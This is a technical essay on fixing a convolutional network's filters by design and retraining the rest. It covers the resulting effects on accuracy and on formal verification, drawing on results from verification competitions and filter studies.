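# Replacing a convolutional network's learned features with chosen ones: effects on accuracy and formal verification

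## Filters, dense layers and formal verification

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a decision in two stages. Its early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, over the image and compute how closely each patch matches each filter. Its later layers are dense, so every input feeds every output, and they combine the filter responses into a decision such as "this digit is a 7". Training on labelled examples normally sets the weights in both stages, but a designer can instead choose the filters and train only the dense layers.

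A classifier for handwritten digits might take greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels and have eight learned filters in its first layer. A designer replaces these with eight edge filters, one for each compass direction. The dense layers were trained on the learned filters' responses, so the designer freezes the edge filters and retrains the dense layers from scratch. The new classifier starts from quantities with a known meaning, such as the strength of a vertical edge at a given spot.

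Replacing learned filters with chosen ones raises the questions of how much accuracy the classifier loses, since training would have picked other filters, and whether it becomes possible to prove more about the classifier, or to prove it faster. A proof here is a mathematical guarantee that holds for every input in some set, which a test score cannot provide.

### From pixels to scores

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, with 0 for black and 1 for white. To apply a 3×3 filter, the program lays its nine weights over a patch of nine pixels, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds the products and adds a constant, the bias. For a filter w with bias b, the response at position (i, j) is

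z(i, j) = b + Σ w(r, s) · x(i + r, j + s),

where the sum runs over the nine cells of the filter. This operation is convolution. A simple filter for vertical edges has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, with no bias. On a uniform patch it gives 0. Where black on the left meets white on the right it gives 3, and on the reverse edge −3.

Sliding the filter across the image produces a 26×26 grid of responses, called its feature map. Eight filters produce eight maps, or channels. Each filter in a second convolutional layer has a separate 3×3 grid of weights for each channel.

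Each response then passes through an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, z). ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so the edge filter above keeps its response to black-to-white edges and loses its response to white-to-black ones. Without such a step, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Many designs then use pooling, which shrinks each map by keeping the largest or average value in every 2×2 block, so a 26×26 map becomes 13×13.

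The digit classifier now holds 8 × 13 × 13 = 1,352 numbers. With a single dense layer, it computes ten weighted sums of all 1,352, one score per digit, and picks the digit with the highest score. That layer has 13,520 weights, while the eight filters have 72 in total. A common view is that the early layers extract features and the dense layers contain the decision logic.

Chosen filters are harder to use in deeper networks, because an ordinary convolutional layer uses the same weights to detect spatial patterns and to combine channels. With 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3×3 filters, it needs 9 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights. Depthwise-separable convolution does this in two steps. A depthwise step applies one 3×3 filter to each input channel and keeps the results separate, which takes 576 weights. A 1×1 convolution then computes 128 weighted sums across the 64 channels at every position,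 which takes 8,192 weights. The total is about 12% of the ordinary layer's. A designer can also fix the 576 spatial weights and let training set the other 8,192, so a network can have fixed filters at every depth and still learn most of its weights.

### What a verifier has to prove

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the standard statement of the problem. A network computes a function f from n input numbers to m output numbers. Given a set X of admissible inputs and a condition ψ on the output, the task is to decide whether

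for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

Verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates ψ. The property holds if they can show that none exists.

Researchers have studied local robustness far more than any other property. Fix an image x₀ and a small number ε, and let X contain every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it assigns all of X to the same class. For an image of a 7, this means that the score for 7 must exceed each of the other nine scores throughout X. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness.

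Local robustness can be specified without defining what a 7 is. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a geometric property, as distinct from domain-specific properties, which depend on what the data mean. The paper's example of a domain-specific property comes from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can write this requirement down directly because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) expresses the condition as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and similar ranges for the remaining inputs.

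This is much harder with camera images. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway and must steer right whenever the aircraft is left of the line. The condition on the output is trivial to write, but the set X is hard to specify because it should contain all images taken from left of the line, and no formula over pixels defines that set. As Cordeiro and colleagues observe, the images a network receives in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, and the common substitute is a small region around each training image, which again gives a geometric property.

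One way round the problem is to put an image generator in front of the network being verified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a benchmark of this kind from an annual contest in which the organisers run rival verifiers on hardware of equal cost. The generator takes an aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line, its heading error and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings, and it passes the resulting image to a steering network. The verifier treats both networks as one network with four inputs, and must prove that the steering output stays within a margin of a simple linear rule. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, 59 by proof and one by counterexample. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, because all others lie outside X.

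### Why exact answers are expensive

Convolution, average pooling and dense layers all compute weighted sums. If a network contained nothing else, a verifier could settle any linear property with linear programming, a fast and mature technique. ReLUs prevent this because each one either passes its input through (the active case) or outputs 0 (the inactive case). Fixing the case for every ReLU makes the network linear again, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The small digit classifier has 8 × 26 × 26 = 5,408 ReLUs.

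Katz and colleagues showed that no clever shortcut is likely to work for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT into a question about a ReLU network. 3-SAT is the classic hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "this or this or this". Every logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and a negated variable enters as 1 − x. A clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

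1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses, and further constraints exclude inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. The output can then come close to the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT, and nobody has one. In the other direction, a correct guess of the active and inactive cases is easy to check by linear programming, which is why the problem is no harder than NP.

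This result concerns the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of them, because many of the ReLUs did not matter to the search. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

The number of ReLUs that are unstable over the set X is what matters in practice. A verifier usually starts by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input of each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u is at most 0, it always gives 0. In both cases it is stable and behaves as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable. For example, suppose each pixel may move by at most 0.05. The vertical-edge filter has six non-zero weights of size 1, so its response can shift by at most 0.3. A patch with response 2 therefore feeds a stable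 ReLU, while a uniform grey patch, with response 0, has a range of −0.3 to 0.3 and feeds an unstable one.

The number of unstable units depends on both how a network is built and what it computes. One VNN-COMP benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network to make stable units unstable without changing any output, and the rewritten network is harder to verify.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

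An incomplete verifier avoids case-splitting by over-approximation. For an unstable ReLU it replaces the bent graph of max(0, z) with the region between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

For the grey patch, the upper line at z = 0 allows an output of 0.15, although the true output is 0. The verifier therefore checks a set that contains every output the network can produce, plus some it cannot. If the property holds for this larger set, it holds for the network, but if it fails, the result is "unknown", because the violations may all be among the extra outputs. Such a method is fast and, in exact arithmetic, never certifies a false property, but the slack tends to build up from layer to layer.

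A complete verifier gives a definite answer if it has enough time. Most use branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0, computes tighter bounds for each and repeats as needed. These verifiers still rely mainly on over-approximation. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), exact solutions are possible when the network and both conditions are piecewise linear, as with ReLUs, though in practice verifiers often relax the problem for efficiency. Running time is exponential in the worst case, so a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some cases unresolved.

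Two results from VNN-COMP 2026 show how much splitting can matter. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, combines a search for counterexamples with over-approximation and never splits. α,β-CROWN, which won the contest, uses branch and bound. On networks that classify malware, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On a set of convolutional networks that the benchmark's designer chose for their difficulty, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 27.

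### The scale of current tools

Seven tools appear in the 2025 ranking of Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and thirteen in that of 2026. α,β-CROWN came first both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases on the main track, by proof or by counterexample. The image classifiers among the benchmarks, with ACAS Xu for comparison, came out as follows for the best tool on each:

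| Networks (VNN-COMP 2026) | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Larger networks are not always harder to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN proved all eighteen of its properties, from changes to a single pixel up to changes to all 150,528 input values, though eighteen is a small sample. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundredth of that size, with weights restricted to +1 and −1, and no tool proved any property of them. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed the images that a simple over-approximation could verify, so the figures are not rates for ordinary images.

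Ladner and colleagues also give results for whole test sets, on networks trained specifically to be provable. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and allowed a change of up to 2/255 per pixel and 1,000 seconds per image. One convolutional network reached 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy, and the verifier timed out on 658 images. A wider version of the same network had higher ordinary accuracy, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, and the verifier timed out on 1,433 images, about one in seven.

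Parameter counts can be a misleading guide to how hard a convolutional network is to verify. A 3×3 filter has nine weights but produces hundreds of responses, each with its own ReLU, and the number of ReLUs is the same whether the weights are designed or learned. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write that the best verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for robustness properties, but that anything beyond a few million remains a challenge. Memory is one reason. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard implementations keep all weights and bounding coefficients on a single graphics processor. They split the weights across two processors and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide dense networks, but found that during branch and bound the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for each neuron used the most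 memory.

Nearly all these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Manino and colleagues show that the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic, can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic, where it gives 0.9375 at 15 and slightly less at a slightly larger input. Such rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs about the idealised network. Proving properties of the code itself is far harder at present. When Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, with networks of at most 170,000 parameters, the tools returned a correct verdict in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%.

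## What it means to impose a feature and retrain the rest

A designer who replaces a network's features may specify the nine weights of a 3×3 filter, specify a chain of computations, or only name the concept that a number should represent. Training then sets the remaining weights, which may be a single dense layer or nearly the whole network. Published experiments differ in both choices, which affect how much accuracy the network keeps and how much anyone knows about the quantities inside it.

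### What a designer can fix

The most literal option is to set each filter's weights by hand. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, chose sixteen 3×3 edge filters in various orientations, eight of them odd (for steps from dark to light) and eight even (for thin lines). In each filter, the weights sum to 0 and their absolute values sum to 1. PFNet18, their version of the standard 18-layer classifier ResNet-18, has 1.46 million parameters and uses the same sixteen filters at every depth, so they chose 144 weights in total.

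A fixed filter in the first layer has a fixed meaning because its input is the image. In deeper layers, a filter's input is a channel shaped by training. A vertical-edge filter there measures how sharply the channel's values change from left to right, but that change can be interpreted only if the channel's meaning is known. Fixed weights need not be meaningful. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze filters at their random initial values. Their networks are a useful control because they separate the effect of fixing a filter from the effect of choosing it well.

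A designer can instead fix the general form of a filter and let training choose the details. The usual form is the Gabor filter, a striped wave that fades out away from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(ωx′ + ψ),

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The four parameters are the frequency of the stripes ω, their orientation θ, their phase ψ and the width of the visible area σ. An 11×11 filter of this form has 121 weights but only four free numbers. Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, used such filters as a first layer. They started from five frequencies and eight orientations, with stripes between 4 and 16 pixels apart, and let training adjust all four parameters. Anyone can read the orientation and spacing of a trained filter from its parameters, but the designer does not know them beforehand. A requirement that mentions stripes at a particular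 angle therefore has to wait until training has finished.

A scattering transform is a fixed cascade of wave-like filters, absolute values and local averages, so the designer specifies the entire computation. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) had to choose only the shape of the basic wave, the number of sizes and angles, and the size of the averaging window. With four sizes and eight angles, the transform turns a 224×224 colour image into 1,251 channels on a 14×14 grid, without any trained weights. Each of these 245,196 numbers has a known formula in terms of pixels, so the designer knows far more about them than about the deeper channels of PFNet18. But the formulas describe geometry, such as the strength of fine vertical stripes in one part of the image, and none of them corresponds to a wing or a runway.

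For a named concept, such as "has wings" or "centre line present", the designer decides what a number should mean but has no formula for computing it. People label example images, and a detector, usually another neural network, learns to predict the labels. Concept bottleneck models base the whole decision on these predicted scores. If the detector has learned to respond to any long pale stripe, its output is still labelled "centre line present". A named concept is usually obviously useful, but the detector may not compute it, whereas the designer of a filter or a scattering transform knows exactly what it computes and has to find out whether it is useful.

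None of this applies when a designer imposes features only at the start of training. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, built a network whose initial weights compute the scattering transform exactly, then trained it to recognise textures. They point out that ordinary training can preserve such a network's layout while its weights drift away from the original algorithm. To limit the drift, they add a penalty, λ‖Θ − Θ₀‖², where Θ₀ is the initial weights, Θ is the current weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. They report that the trained filters still look like wavelets. This helps people understand the network, but a statement that was exactly true of the original filters is now only approximately true, and a proof would have to use the new weights.

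### What training still sets

Dense-only retraining trains only the network's head, which is the dense layers at its end. The digit classifier, with its 13,520 dense weights, is an example. Every input to the head keeps the meaning the designer gave it, but the head has to do all the remaining computation, and a single dense layer can do little by itself. Without a ReLU or other non-linear step, the features and a one-layer head amount to a single weighted sum of pixels. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) notes that linear features cannot improve a linear classifier.

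A designer can also let training set the mixing weights, which are the weights of the 1×1 convolutions, as in PFNet18. Every filter keeps its designed spatial pattern, while training determines what each channel represents.

The loosest arrangement imposes a first layer and trains every layer after it. *GaborNet* uses this arrangement, though its first layer is itself partly learned. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) also uses it, with Gabor filters preprocessing the images for three standard networks. It trains these networks on images taken at certain distances and tests them on images taken at all the others. In this arrangement, only the first layer's outputs have a designed meaning, and many learned layers may separate them from the head.

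Accuracy in one of these arrangements is a poor guide to accuracy in the others. The clearest evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, where researchers have trained several kinds of network on top of scattering features. The figures below for the linear and dense heads come from *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019), and the others come from Oyallon and colleagues.

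| What training sets on top of scattering features | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| One linear layer | 26.1% |
| Dense layers, with two hidden layers of 4,096 units | 42.0% |
| Three 1×1 convolutions, then dense layers | 57.0% |
| A ten-layer ResNet | 68.7% |
| *For comparison:* ResNet-18 with nothing fixed | 68.9% |

The dense layers after the 1×1 convolutions were narrower, at 1,524 units, so a bigger head does not explain the rise from 42.0% to 57.0%. The ten-layer ResNet worked on a finer grid of features, 28×28 instead of 14×14, which may also have contributed to the last rise. Scattering features matched ResNet-18 only when followed by a ten-layer trained network, so a designer who wants a head that works directly on known quantities should expect accuracy closer to 42%. On CIFAR-10, an easier task with ten classes, Oyallon and colleagues found a smaller gap, between 84.7% for dense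 layers on scattering features and 93.1% for a trained ResNet on them.

Imposing only the first layer can leave accuracy almost unchanged. On ImageNet, Alekseev and Bobe's network with a Gabor first layer reached 56.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for the ordinary version. The seven layers after it were all trained, so the experiment does not measure the effect of training only the head.

The amount of training data also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared a fixed scattering transform, fixed wavelets with learned 1×1 convolutions, and wavelets adjusted during training. The adjustable wavelets did best when training images were very scarce. On photographs of materials, the least texture-like of the four datasets, fixed wavelets with learned 1×1 convolutions overtook them as the number of training images increased.

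### Why mixing weights can undo the choice of filters

The large gain from mixing weights has a simple algebraic explanation, which also shows what a designer gives up. Suppose K fixed filters w₁, …, w_K act on a single image x, and a 1×1 convolution then adds up their responses with learned mixing weights a₁, …, a_K. Leaving out biases, which only add a constant, the output at position (i, j) is

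y(i, j) = Σₖ aₖ · [ Σ wₖ(r, s) · x(i + r, j + s) ],

where the inner sum runs over the nine cells (r, s) of a filter. Both sums are finite, so their order can be swapped:

y(i, j) = Σ [ Σₖ aₖ · wₖ(r, s) ] · x(i + r, j + s).

The new bracket contains one number for each cell, so it is a 3×3 filter. Fixed filters followed by a 1×1 convolution are therefore equivalent to a single convolution with the filter Σₖ aₖwₖ, which training can adjust. Gavrikov and Keuper state the same result for layers with many channels.

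For example, take the vertical-edge filter V and the horizontal-edge filter H. With both mixing weights equal to 1, the network computes V + H:

| V | H | V + H |
|---|---|---|
| −1  0  1 | −1 −1 −1 | −2 −1  0 |
| −1  0  1 |  0  0  0 | −1  0  1 |
| −1  0  1 |  1  1  1 |  0  1  2 |

If the designer supplies only a vertical-edge and a horizontal-edge filter, training can still produce a diagonal-edge filter by adding them. More generally, it can produce any weighted sum of the fixed filters. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, so any 3×3 filter can be written as a weighted sum of nine linearly independent ones, and the mixing weights can be found by solving nine linear equations. Imposing nine such filters therefore doesn't restrict the layer, which can compute exactly what an ordinary learned layer can. Nine random filters would work equally well in principle, since they are linearly independent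 with probability 1.

The mixing weights' freedom depends on the network's layout. In the first layer of PFNet18, all sixteen filters act on each of the red, green and blue channels, so the argument applies to each colour separately. In later layers only one filter acts on each channel, so the mixing weights can only rescale that filter. Gavrikov and Keuper's frozen filters each cover all input channels at once. With 64 input channels, such a filter has 576 weights, so 64 of them span at most 64 of 576 dimensions. Gavrikov and Keuper loosened this substantial restriction in a separate experiment by using many times more frozen filters. Their results for standard networks fit the algebra. With random frozen filters, networks with a 1×1 convolution after the spatial one lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while networks without it lost at least 16.

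The proof requires that nothing non-linear comes between the filters and the 1×1 convolution. PFNet18 has a ReLU there, which removes negative responses before the mixing weights can use them. A pair of filters with opposite signs solves this problem, because

ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u

for every number u. If u = −2, for instance, the left side is 0 − 2. With w and −w both acting on a channel, the mixing weights can subtract one output from the other and recover the original response. Zarka, Guth and Mallat use this identity to show that a ReLU need not lose information, and the pool of sixteen filters in PFNet18 includes some that are sign-flipped copies of others.

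The mixing weights can also treat the two halves differently, which no linear filter can do. This seems to improve accuracy. When Linse and colleagues removed the ReLU, so that the algebra above held exactly, accuracy on a dataset of flower photographs fell from 80.7% to 75.2%. The span of the fixed filters therefore explains only part of what these networks can do.

### What the head cannot recover

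Training can combine features in many ways, but it cannot bring back information that they have lost. Consider two flat grey images, one with brightness 0.2 at every pixel and one with brightness 0.8. If a filter's weights sum to zero, its response to a flat patch of brightness c is

z = b + c · Σ w(r, s) = b,

whatever the value of c. Both images produce the same response b at every position, for every such filter. The ReLU and pooling steps then work on identical numbers, and the head receives identical inputs. No choice of head weights can give the two images different scores. If one has the label "dark" and the other "light", the network must get at least one of them wrong.

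Requiring the weights to sum to zero removes one of the nine dimensions of the space of 3×3 filters, and PFNet18's filters span the other eight. Before any ReLU or pooling, these filters discard only one of the 784 dimensions of a 28×28 image, its overall brightness. If two images produce the same filter responses, their difference must be constant on each 3×3 patch, and because neighbouring patches overlap, it must be the same constant everywhere.

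This argument assumes that the network does not pad the image. Many networks add a border of zeros around the image so that the feature map keeps its size. At the left border, the left column of the vertical-edge filter then covers zeros and the right column covers the image, which gives a response of 3c. The two flat images produce responses of 0.6 and 2.4 there, so a head could separate them by an edge that the padding created.

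A cleaner fix is to add one averaging filter, with all nine weights equal to 1/9. Its response to a flat patch of value c is c, so the two images give 0.2 and 0.8. Together, the nine filters span all 3×3 filters. Any filter whose weights sum to S equals S times the averaging filter plus a filter whose weights sum to zero. For example, a network can copy the centre pixel by adding the local average to the centre's deviation from that average. The deviation filter has 8/9 in the middle and −1/9 in the other eight cells. The scattering transform used by Oyallon and colleagues also combines a local average with zero-sum wavelets.

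Whether to restore the lost information about average brightness depends on the task. Linse and colleagues deliberately left out the averaging component because they expected this to steer the network towards edges and shapes. The class of a handwritten digit does not depend on the overall brightness of the scan, so losing this information is harmless there and may even help. A network that has to distinguish day from night would need it.

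Some sets of filters discard more than their designer might expect. Suppose the eight compass filters in the digit classifier are rotations of the vertical-edge filter. Filters for opposite directions then differ only in sign, so the eight span four dimensions. Each filter responds only to differences between pixels on opposite sides of the centre. In a pattern of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, these pixels are always equal. All eight responses are therefore zero, as they are for a flat grey patch, and no dense layer can tell the stripes from the patch. The even filters in PFNet18 do respond to these stripes.

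The principle holds for any features and any head. Write φ(x) for the features of an image x, and g for the head. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)). The best a head can do for a given value v of the features is to name the class that is most common among images with that value. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed

Σᵥ max_c P(φ(x) = v and the class of x is c).

In the flat-image example, this limit is 50% when there are equal numbers of dark and light images. Named concepts also impose such a limit. If the only concepts are "has wings" and "has jet engines", every jet airliner gets the same pair of values, so no head can distinguish one airliner model from another.

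Zarka, Guth and Mallat prove that if a linear calculation can recover the image from its features, the best linear head on those features is at least as accurate as the best linear classifier on the pixels. Nine independent 3×3 filters meet this condition, even with a ReLU, if each also appears with its sign reversed. However, training on a limited number of images may not find the best head.

PFNet18 loses information in its shortcut connections as well as in its filters. Three of these connections keep only every second pixel in each direction, so a line one pixel wide can vanish. When Linse and colleagues blurred the feature maps before this step, which spreads the line onto pixels that are kept, accuracy on the flower photographs rose from 72.4% to 80.7%. The same change made no significant difference to ResNet-18, whose ordinary convolutional layers have more chances to pass the line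 on because they apply many different learned filters to each channel, whereas PFNet18 applies one.

A designer can check for such losses by trying to rebuild images from their features. Oyallon and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until its scattering features matched those of a photograph. With averaging windows of up to 16 pixels, this reproduced the photograph well. With windows of 32 or 64 pixels, several corners and borders were wrong even though the features still matched almost perfectly. Two visibly different images can therefore have nearly the same features, and a head that must separate them has to magnify a tiny difference. For this reason, Oyallon and colleagues kept the windows in their classifiers below 32 pixels.

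## Accuracy with fixed filters throughout the network

A network can keep almost all its accuracy on ImageNet with fixed spatial filters at every depth, as long as training still sets the mixing weights. The clearest evidence comes from Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*. They froze the spatial filters of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network, using only eight distinct patterns throughout, and trained the other weights for 300 passes through the data. The figures are averages over three runs.

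| Spatial filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| All learned | 82.79% ± 0.09 |
| Eight "master key" filters, frozen | 82.70% ± 0.02 |
| Eight idealised filters, frozen | 82.54% ± 0.03 |
| Eight idealised filters with trainable widths | 82.61% ± 0.06 |

The master key filters come from trained networks, and the idealised filters are simple formulas that approximate them. Using master key filters lowers accuracy by about as much as it varies between runs. Using idealised filters lowers it by 0.25 percentage points, or about 125 of the 50,000 test images.

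### Where the eight filters come from

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 18 blocks, which contain 6,624 filters of size 7×7. Each block applies one of these filters to each channel, then mixes the channels with two 1×1 convolutions separated by a non-linear step. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues argue that filters in deep layers stay general, rather than specialising in particular classes of object as was once commonly assumed. The workshop version of *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* reports that filters from a network trained on one dataset still perform well when frozen in a network for another.

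Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the set to eight. As Lindeberg and colleagues describe it, the method first used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to compress each trained 7×7 filter to a single number. Sampling different values of that number produced a range of candidate filters. The method then replaced every filter in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest candidate f, rescaled and shifted to a·f + b. Finally, a greedy search discarded the least important candidates one at a time, measuring the change in accuracy after each removal. Accuracy stayed stable down to eight candidates.

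Six of the eight filters compute differences. Four of these each compare a position with one immediate neighbour (above, below, left or right). The other two are broader and compare the positions on either side of it, one horizontally and one vertically. The seventh filter sharpens, and the eighth blurs slightly.

Lindeberg and colleagues noticed that these resemble the filters of scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how a vision system should represent an image at different levels of blur. The theory starts from desirable properties of such a system and derives Gaussian blurs and their derivatives as the natural filters for its first layer. On a grid of pixels, the appropriate blur in one direction has weights

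T(n) = e^(−σ²) · I_n(σ²),

where n is the distance from the centre, σ sets the width and I_n is the modified Bessel function of order n. Multiplying a horizontal and a vertical blur gives a two-dimensional blur T(m, n). The difference filters then have formulas such as

T(m + 1, n) − T(m, n) and [T(m + 1, n) − T(m − 1, n)] / 2,

for the narrow and broad horizontal versions. The sharpening filter keeps the centre pixel and subtracts about half of a blurred second derivative. Seven of the filters need a horizontal and a vertical width, and the sharpening filter needs one width and a strength. These 16 numbers replace 8 × 49 = 392 weights.

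Lindeberg and colleagues still had to choose the formulas' widths. One option was to minimise the differences between each formula's weights and those of the learned filter. The method that worked best instead matched the spread of the two sets of weights, measured as the variance of the weights' positions, ignoring their signs. Variance multiplies each weight by its squared distance from the centre, so a little noise at the border makes a filter seem much too wide. The researchers therefore gave the outer weights less influence.

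Lindeberg and colleagues compared the methods by putting the idealised filters into a trained network without further training. The best method gave 65.7% accuracy, and the others gave between 61.0% and 64.0%. Filters that look much like the originals therefore lower accuracy by about 17 points until the rest of the network adapts to them. Retraining only the head after this swap should give at least roughly 65.7%, because the old head could be kept. The researchers did not measure how much of the lost accuracy this would recover.

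### Whether a designer could have chosen them

These results do not yet show that a designer can choose a network's filters, because much of the design came from trained networks. The eight patterns came from trained filters. Lindeberg and colleagues also classified every filter in a fully trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny by its closest idealised type and assigned that type to the same channel in the new network. The remaining weights started from a network that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of images, so the paper's description "trained from scratch" needs qualifying.

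The filters seem easy to design in one respect, because their exact widths hardly matter. When Lindeberg and colleagues let training adjust the widths separately in each channel, many widths moved well away from the fitted values, but accuracy rose by only 0.06 points. A designer who knew the eight general shapes could probably have guessed adequate widths.

There is also evidence that the shapes are predictable. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained VGG-11, an older network with eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the filter weights, which records how strongly the weights at any two positions in a filter vary together. Its leading eigenvectors are the patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters. These patterns were nearly the same in every layer from the second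 onwards. They were also similar for filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. They appeared even when the training images had random labels.

If the same patterns appear whatever the task, a designer can fix them before seeing any labels. Guth and Ménard fixed five of the patterns and their negatives, applied all ten to every channel, and trained the mixing weights. They report that the network recovered most of its performance but give no figure for the drop.

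The copied assignment of filters to channels may matter less than it appears. Linse and colleagues assigned PFNet18's filters to channels in a fixed rotation, with channel i receiving filter i mod 16. They argue that the order makes no difference to what the network can learn, because the preceding mixing weights can send any signal to any channel. The argument is weaker for a network that starts with pretrained mixing weights, because those weights already suit a particular assignment. Lindeberg and colleagues did not test a different assignment.

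A more serious limitation is that they fixed only a small share of the network's weights. The 6,624 frozen filters have 324,576 weights, while the learned 1×1 convolutions in the blocks, which expand the number of channels fourfold and then reduce it again, have about 25.9 million. The layers that shrink the feature maps between stages also kept their learned weights, about 1.5 million in total, as did the first layer, which turns each 4×4 block of pixels into 96 channels. Even the earliest frozen filters therefore act on learned channels, whose meaning a designer does not know in advance.

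Many of the frozen filters also change their input only slightly. In 4,176 of the 6,624 channels (63%), the filter is the slight blur, which at the fitted width puts about half its weight on the centre and about 9% on each of the four nearest neighbours. The six difference filters together account for 23% of the channels.

### Sixteen edge filters chosen by hand

PFNet18 is a better test of how freely a designer can choose filters, because Linse and colleagues chose its filters themselves and applied them directly to the pixels. They say they chose these filters partly because rough edge filters often appear in trained networks. Their choice therefore drew on knowledge from earlier training, though they didn't fit the filters to any particular network.

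The network applies the sixteen edge filters to each colour channel of a 224×224-pixel image, producing 48 maps. After a ReLU, learned mixing weights combine these into 64 channels. Max pooling then halves their width and height. Each of the next eight blocks applies two rounds of fixed filtering and learned mixing, and has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. Finally, the network averages each of the last block's 512 channels over the whole image and passes the averages to a single dense layer.

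This design has 13% of ResNet-18's 11.23 million parameters. Linse and colleagues trained both networks from random initial weights on six datasets and averaged the results of five runs.

| Dataset | Training images | PFNet18 | ResNet-18 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 2,020 | 65.6% | 57.2% | +8.4 |
| Flowers102 | 2,040 | 80.7% | 73.4% | +7.3 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 5,994 | 53.0% | 58.5% | −5.5 |
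| FGVC-Aircraft | 6,667 | 75.5% | 73.3% | +2.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 77.1% | 77.9% | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.2% | 94.3% | −2.2 |

Fixed filters clearly helped on the two smallest datasets, but results on the others vary with no obvious pattern. The bird results are the hardest to explain, since that dataset is also small, with about 30 training images per class. One possible explanation is that filters whose weights sum to zero respond to the boundary of a coloured area but not to its colour, and plumage colour can identify a bird. However, colour also helps to distinguish flowers, and PFNet18 did well on those. Linse and colleagues did not test the cause.

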